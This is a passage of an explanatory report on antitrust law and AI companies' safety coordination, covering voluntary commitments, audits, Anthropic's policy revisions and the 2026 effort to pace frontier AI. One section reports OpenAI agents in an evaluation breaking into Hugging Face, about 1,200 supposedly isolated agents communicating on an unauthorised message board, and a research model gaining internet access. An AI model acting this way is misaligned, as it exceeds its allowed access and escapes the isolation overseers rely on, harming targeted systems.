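European Union law also bans agreements that restrict competition, but it exempts those that meet four conditions. They must improve production or promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain no unnecessary restrictions, and leave real competition in the market. In principle, even a limit on output can qualify.

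In a decision published in 2000, the European Commission allowed companies that made nearly all of Europe's washing machines to agree to stop making and importing the least efficient models. It counted both buyers' savings on electricity and the benefit to society of less pollution in the agreement's favor. American judges would have had difficulty counting the reduction in pollution after *Professional Engineers*.

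European officials still punish cooperation that holds back safety or environmental technology. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it revealed the arrangement. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that Europe's top competition enforcer sees competition as a safeguard, so the possibility of exemption does not mean that officials favour a joint slowdown of AI.

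### Proposals for a safety exemption

Amodei's essay acknowledged the legal problem and suggested that the US government could mediate talks between the companies, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman's view that nobody needed to wait for an exemption doesn't necessarily contradict this, since companies can probably compare test methods lawfully already. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. A binding pause is different, and a waiver for conversations would not cover it. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

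New guidance from the enforcement agencies would be the quickest change. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, and several submissions asked for protection for joint safety work. But guidance does not bind courts or private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented the subscribers' suit. State attorneys general could still sue too.

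Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a specific plan. The process suits a detailed proposal better than an open-ended promise to cooperate. It takes more work than relying on general guidance, and neither stops a customer from suing.

Congress could close that gap. A 2015 law already exempts companies from antitrust liability when they share information about cybersecurity threats, and Felstead suggests a similar exemption for serious risks from AI. This would let a company warn its rivals that a model had shown a dangerous ability, but it would not necessarily let them all agree to stop work on similar models.

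Congress could also extend the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which it passed to encourage joint research and later widened to cover joint production. Courts judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason instead of condemning them outright, and members can limit damages to the actual loss. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes amending it to cover restrictions triggered by specific safety events, such as the discovery of a dangerous capability, through a public process with time limits and review. Congress would probably also have to specify that safety counts as a benefit. Otherwise a court applying the rule of reason could still reject the companies' main justification, as the Supreme Court did with the engineers.

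All of these proposals face political resistance. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to such an exemption (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies seek both regulation and an exemption (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the regulation would keep new competitors out. Critics of big companies agree, and Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

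Whether this suspicion of regulatory capture is fair depends on the terms. A pause that binds only the leading companies gives smaller ones time to catch up. A pause that binds everyone at the same level of capability would leave the leaders in front, and licences that only rich companies can afford would do more to keep newcomers out.

The safest legal route to a binding pause is a statute that orders one, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. *Noerr* lets them lobby for that statute together. They would therefore have to campaign jointly before they could safely pause together, and they would have to persuade officials who suspect that such campaigns serve the companies' own interests.

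## Audits of AI companies' joint promises, 2023 to mid-2026

Before AI companies talked about slowing down together, they had made safety promises that carried much less legal risk. Each company made its promises to a government or to the public, and its rivals could not enforce them. Researchers have since compared some of these promises with what the companies published about their own conduct.

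### The White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the request of the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations covered the same issues. The three-page document set no penalties and did not assign anyone to check compliance.

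Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on documents the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks and press reports. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. The commitment to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators covering secure storage, a programme to detect disloyal staff, and limits on who could access the weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief could use them to run a copy. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores. The whole team then settled the rest.

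The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13.

| What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Help people recognise AI-made images and audio | 92% |
| Report publicly what models can do, their limits and their risks | 64% |
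| Research social risks, such as bias and loss of privacy | 55% |
| Share information about dangers with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Have testers attack models to find dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming") | 35% |
| Use AI on problems such as disease, and help people understand it | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

The highest score is inflated because half of the companies made no image or audio models but still each received full marks, 4 of the 30 points, for a promise that did not apply to them. The other eight averaged 84 per cent, which would still put this commitment first.

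Wang and colleagues give two averages for the commitment on model weights because they list Palantir in their text among eleven companies with no evidence but give it full marks in their table. This commitment has the lowest average either way. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their testers had covered every danger on the White House's list and that they shared non-public information with the government.

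### Missing evidence and broken promises

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may still have kept its promise, since only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Describing defences in detail may also help thieves, so the low score for protecting weights could partly reflect sensible secrecy. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company had published evidence for each security indicator, so the others could probably disclose more. Secrecy is a much weaker excuse for the eight companies that scored zero on the promise to reward outsiders who report weaknesses, because a reward works only if people know about it.

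The scores can also make companies look better than they are. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting child exploitation. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which any seller would want to do even without a commitment. Because the researchers did not score the companies' conduct before July 2023, they cannot show which practices the commitments caused.

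Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading companies' shared safety body, averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the other signatories. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45 per cent. The two comparisons overlap heavily, because the July group consisted of the Forum's six members and Inflection. Inflection scored only 37 per cent, so signing early does not seem to have raised scores by itself, though one company is weak evidence.

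Forum membership may not have caused the higher scores either. The Forum requires applicants to have a record of safety work, so it selects companies that were already likely to do well. Responsible Care, by contrast, attracted the dirtier chemical companies. Forum members also build the kind of model the commitments were written for, while some other signatories mostly don't develop models. Membership itself also met one of the indicators, belonging to a body that shares information about risks, which accounts for about 3 points of the 34-point gap.

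### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more joined later, bringing the total to 20. Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure severe risks and at what threshold it would consider them intolerable. The companies agreed to publish their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields' summary, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

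The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the threshold. This is joint restraint, because a company that kept the promise might have to give up a product. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and could set them high enough that it never has to give up a product.

By late 2025, eight of the 20 signatories had published no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI. The signatories had promised to publish their frameworks, so secrecy can't explain these failures.

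Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the 12 frameworks that did appear. Their 65 weighted criteria, based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and who is responsible for doing so. All the scores were low, which they think may be natural in such a young field. They were more concerned that the commitments are too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

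*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) considers how outside reviewers could check whether an AI company follows its safety framework. They could grade each commitment as written, but vague wording would leave much to their judgment. They could instead turn the commitments into specific controls and test those, as auditors already do in finance.

### What the Frontier Model Forum does

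Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, the day before the Seoul commitments came out. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, its members fund it through fees and supply its board, and it does not lobby. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts its 2025 revenue at $3 million, or about $500,000 per member.

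The Forum publishes guidance on testing models and writing safety frameworks. It also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research programme funded by the four founding companies and several philanthropists. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in November 2025. One grant paid for a 322-question test of how well a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research.

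*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes an agreement to share safety information that the Forum's members signed in March 2025. They may tell one another about flaws in their models, dangerous new abilities, and attempts to steal or tamper with the models. Sharing is voluntary and limited to members. In February 2026 the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The update gives no numbers and doesn't reveal whether every member contributed. The Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier AI companies next.

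Firms have good reasons to keep this agreement going. A company that learns about a jailbreak can protect its own model, and companies outside the Forum don't get the information, which makes it a selective incentive in Olson's sense. The agreement also doesn't require members to sell less or delay a release.

The Forum has little power over a member that breaks a safety promise. Its mandate is to identify good practice, support research and help companies share information, not to inspect members' models, fine members or order them to stop work. The board could perhaps decide that a member no longer had the required safety record, but it consists of the members' own employees, one from each company. An expelled company would also lose little beyond the shared information and some prestige. By contrast, a bank that the New York Clearing House expelled lost its access to emergency credit,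 and an electricity company that left the nuclear industry's Institute risked losing its insurance.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

AI companies made their most demanding promises in their individual safety policies. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, Anthropic promised to adopt stricter safeguards as its models became more capable, and not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months.

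The policy seems to have changed Anthropic's behavior. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop better filters against requests that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The company put the stricter safeguards into use in May 2025.

But from its start in 2023, the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened this exception so that it could also lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

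OpenAI added a similar clause to its policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. Under the clause, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Even with these conditions, such clauses allow one careless company to lower the standard for the others.

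On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the promise to pause. In its announcement it gave three reasons:

- Its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act.
- American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had gained little attention at the federal level.
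- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. The research organisation RAND had judged security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Slashdot, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement.

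The new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to keep at least its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves has become a recommendation for the industry. Some other promises depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
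| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case | Delay until its own safeguards match or exceed theirs |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

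A "highly capable" model is one that could, for example, replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost. None of these promises covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, although Anthropic gave that danger as a reason for the rewrite. In April 2026, Anthropic revised the policy to clarify that the company might pause in other situations too. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says "we would strongly consider pausing", which does not commit Anthropic to doing so.

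### Was the promise to pause ever real?

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund say they at first disliked the change. They argue that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking it would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. They add that an actual pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else, and that a report admitting the risk is too high while defending the release will not have the same effect.

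They also worry that companies that modelled their policies on Anthropic's will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. They argue that if no company can solve the problem alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

On balance, though, they came to favour the rewrite. They had already thought a pause unlikely and prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. In place of the old promise, Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports, which explain why it went ahead with its models and can cover models it uses only internally. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic still largely assesses itself, because it sets its own goals and must get independent review only in narrow circumstances.

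Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by noting that earlier versions had allowed for revision if rivals did not make similar commitments. He conceded that it had been "easy to get the impression" of a binding promise. If Anthropic would have used that exception anyway, the rewrite changed very little. If fear of embarrassment would have stopped the company from using it, the rewrite removed the strongest restraint in any of these policies. Nobody can test which is true, because Anthropic changed the policy before it had to decide whether to use the exception.

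In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, Felstead reports. Three months later, leaders of several companies publicly backed a slower pace.

### How durable the promises have been

The White House commitments still exist, unlike the Biden administration's executive order on AI, which the next administration revoked. Their terms were vague from the start but have not been weakened. It is partly unknown whether the companies kept them, because the only detailed audit stops in December 2024 and relies on what the companies chose to publish.

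The Seoul commitments also still exist, and more companies have signed them. In signing, Anthropic and OpenAI promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they can't keep below their thresholds, with no exception for careless rivals. But policies that let a company relax because a competitor has done so are hard to reconcile with that promise. The companies have therefore weakened the terms in their own documents, while the shared text has stayed the same.

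The duty to publish a framework is more secure now that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require one by law. Anthropic meets these requirements through a separate compliance document, so the laws don't stop it from loosening its voluntary policy.

The Forum passes the first two tests of durability because it has grown from four members to six and its information-sharing agreement is still in force. But its members promised very little, and the only evidence that they shared anything comes from the Forum itself.

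Anthropic's policy survives in name, but it has gone through nine versions in less than three years. The company publishes a list of changes, so outsiders can see which way the terms have moved:

- In March 2025 it dropped a promise to design the tests for each new safety level in advance.
- In May 2025, the month it put its stricter safeguards into use, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its security standard had to cover.
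- In April 2026 it strengthened oversight by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, request outside review of Risk Reports.
- In July 2026 it stopped guaranteeing all staff with regular clearance access to the unredacted reports, and promised it to at least 200 employees instead.

Williams and Freund found that the February rewrite did not lower any existing safeguard. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but the review checks whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its models are safe.

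## The 2026 attempt to agree on a slower pace

In July 2026, employees of competing AI companies signed a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), about AI that can do AI research. They feared that progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier", so that slowing down would be possible if it became necessary. They didn't ask any company to slow down. The statement eventually had 1,386 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

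The signatories gave up very little by signing, but some explained why their employers would not slow down on their own. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted companies to begin designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

In early August, the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others and agreed on a voluntary framework for the most advanced models. The administration kept the text private, which made smaller AI companies unhappy (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

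### From a break-in to nine hours of agreement

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction.

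On Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called for slower progress for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He worried that a more capable group could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He also asked every frontier company to act as if the incident had been its own, much as nuclear companies came to see themselves as one another's hostages after Three Mile Island.

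Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Now, he argued, an extra year or two would be useful, since current models show both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
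2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei wrote that the second would need government support because competition law makes some kinds of coordination difficult. He also defined pacing loosely, as taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, rather than halting training.

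Three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. The table draws on the timeline in Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) and on ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

| | What he said | What he promised | What he left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Companies must improve their models more slowly | To give outside evaluators employee-like access | Limits for the whole industry and for the world |
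| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | Nothing specific | What SpaceXAI would do |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "we need to pace the frontier" | To admit evaluators too | When they would start, and how much slower OpenAI would go |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The essay "points towards the right path forward" | Nothing specific | The details, which he said "need working through" |

The four leaders agreed on a direction, and two promised to let outsiders in, but none promised a particular delay. Berkowitz noted that the companies still had to agree on what "slow" meant.

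They had a political reason to speak when they did. Congressional elections were less than two months away, members of Congress were pressing to act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause by law. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought slowing AI development would be good. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model predicts that an industry will offer restraint under these conditions.

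David Sacks, a former White House official who advises Trump on AI, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the call to slow down was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected from the other side of politics. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all.

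Karpf's point has some merit, because Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slows by the same amount, the leader keeps its lead. But the leader also loses the most if it slows and the others don't. The companies' conduct is therefore better evidence of their motives than the essay is.

The companies had been talking before the essay came out. On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He saw no need for an antitrust waiver, although Amodei had suggested one for certain safety conversations. Three days later, subscribers sued all four companies over the alleged slowdown deal.

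### The accord of 29 September

The industry's first joint document after the essay was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump signed on 29 September with Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Musk. Its terms covered safety checks but not the pace of development. Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

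The accord fits on one page. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists its four layers as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Each company promised to:

- run "robust internal controls" that track what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them hacking into other systems;
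- give its own oversight staff enough power to make those controls work;
- bring in an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls are working;
- set up a committee of its board to evaluate the internal and external reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The accord's text states that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law, but earlier the same day Trump had said he would never stifle AI's growth.

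Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including on safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that anyone should put so much faith in self-policing. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports both views and adds that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised them before. Amodei stressed that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

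A company that keeps every promise in the accord pays for an auditor and some staff but does not have to delay any release or sell less, so the accord is mostly joint campaigning. But it does include outside auditors, which the 2023 White House commitments lacked and which Responsible Care took 15 years to require.

### Carrying it out

Trump had suggested that about ten people would watch over the companies. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). One of its vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission chairman, who had said he was suspicious of AI companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption.

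The accord set no deadlines. The first were set on 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to convene an independent board committee by that date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

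Each company will choose its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI audits, so a rule requiring accreditation would bring it business, but the question is fair. The nuclear industry's inspectors came from one institute, which graded every plant by the same standard. Six auditors hired separately could each use a different one.

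Anthropic began earlier than the accord required. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It argued that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

Сизов (2026) describes the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can make them remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customers' data or details of how its models are built. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a removal was justified.

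METR published its first results under this arrangement on 5 November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Outsiders could not easily have reached that view from Anthropic's public report, because METR also had a private version and other internal data.

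METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also showed a limit of the arrangement. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose where they rested on hidden evidence. But the theory of repeated games suggests that rivals keep a promise when they can see whether the others are keeping it. Competitors have to trust METR's judgment, because Anthropic can't show them the evidence without helping them catch up.

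### Two proposals on one day

On 30 November Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed limits on AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a pace for frontier development as a whole. Altman and Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

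Amodei's speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after it finished training a significantly more capable model before using that model to improve later frontier models, according to 凤凰网's *美国巨头“摔杯为号”！同意推迟模型训练，人类应该拿回AI的控制权了* (2026), a Chinese comparison of the two proposals. People would use the time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards.

Anthropic planned to try a 14-day version on itself. If a company finished a new model every 180 days and normally used each one from the first day to help build the next, a 90-day wait would remove half of that help and a 60-day wait a third, but a 14-day wait would remove only about 8 per cent. The rule would also be hard to enforce from outside, since only someone inside the company could see which model its researchers were using. That is probably why Amodei paired it with embedded evaluators.

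He also revealed that Anthropic had postponed training its next model, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, would begin in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

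*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) describes a pause in pretraining, but Anthropic continued its other work and moved some technical staff from training and running models to safety and security. This is the clearest case of restraint in the episode, because Anthropic gave up time, which its rivals wanted, without waiting for them to do the same. However, the evidence comes from Anthropic itself, and outsiders can't tell how long the work would have taken anyway.

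Some critics thought Amodei had asked for too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement would probably be necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to allow time for negotiations, and resume slowly only if they failed. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this last belief more than he argues for it. The disagreement depends mainly on how long safety research needs. If a year or two would be enough, a slowdown among American companies could provide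 much of that time, but if it needs a decade, their lead will run out first.

Under OpenAI's proposal, the limit on AI's ability relative to people's can rise as safety methods improve, and a company must show adequate safeguards before its models pass each threshold. Altman and Brockman argued that shared rules would prevent careful companies from falling behind. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

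### A dispute over the yardstick

OpenAI did suggest a way to measure progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. At each word, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came. If a model gave two successive words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the geometric mean is √(0.5 × 0.125), or 0.25, so its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

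OpenAI called this measure its "closest approximation of model IQ". Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, had proposed it the previous week and published the company's scores.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own scores and offered to collaborate, but he objected to using perplexity for this purpose. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. This training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it much better at predicting text, so a company at the perplexity limit could keep making its models more capable within the rules.

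The choice of measure also determines which company reaches a limit first, so each has a commercial reason to prefer a measure on which it would reach the limit later. Neither company's figures show whether this influenced its position. Still, two rivals published scores on the same measure within two weeks. Companies need some way to measure whether the others are keeping a shared limit before they can keep it themselves.

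### A joint statement on cryptography

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they could agree quickly when their interests matched. They disclosed in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first, and they withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms.

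Two days earlier, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House had announced that the AI task force and the companies "reiterated the government's assessment" that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency had reportedly asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. The companies' joint statement announced new safeguards and limits on access to the findings, but no pause.

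Withholding a discovery is a sacrifice for companies that publish breakthroughs to attract staff and customers. But both companies also depend on the cryptography in question, and moved up their own switch to newer standards to the first half of 2027. A company that published an attack would endanger its own systems along with everyone else's, so this promise is much easier to keep than a promise to train models more slowly.

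### Promises that depend on rivals

A unilateral commitment binds a company whatever its rivals do. A conditional commitment takes effect only if something happens first, such as rivals accepting the same limit. In a mutual commitment, companies make promises to one another, and each relies on the others to keep theirs.

| Promise | Kind | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic admits outside evaluators | Unilateral | METR has published its first findings |
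| Anthropic delays training its next model | Unilateral | Training due to start in January |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones | Unilateral | Planned |
| OpenAI admits outside evaluators | Unilateral, in answer to Anthropic | The accord requires an auditor by 31 December |
| Anthropic slows or pauses if other leading developers verifiably do (June) | Conditional | Condition not met |
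| OpenAI accepts shared limits on AI's ability | Conditional on an agreement | No limit set |
| Six companies accept audits and board reviews | Parallel promises to the government | First deadlines on 31 December |
| Anthropic and OpenAI withhold cryptographic findings | Closest to mutual | One day old |

Six companies signed the one-page accord, but each company's duties concern only its own controls. If Meta never hires an auditor, OpenAI's promise doesn't change and OpenAI has no right to complain. By 6 December no company had publicly promised another that it would develop AI more slowly. Competition law gives them a strong reason not to, but they also hadn't settled what measure such a promise would use.

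### Pauses, releases and share sales

OpenAI did stop work several times. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, and on 28 September it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Altman told CNBC the next day that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model". OpenAI later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". The pauses probably delayed its work, but the September one was a response to a failure in its own systems. A company worried about liability might have done the same without any talk of pacing.

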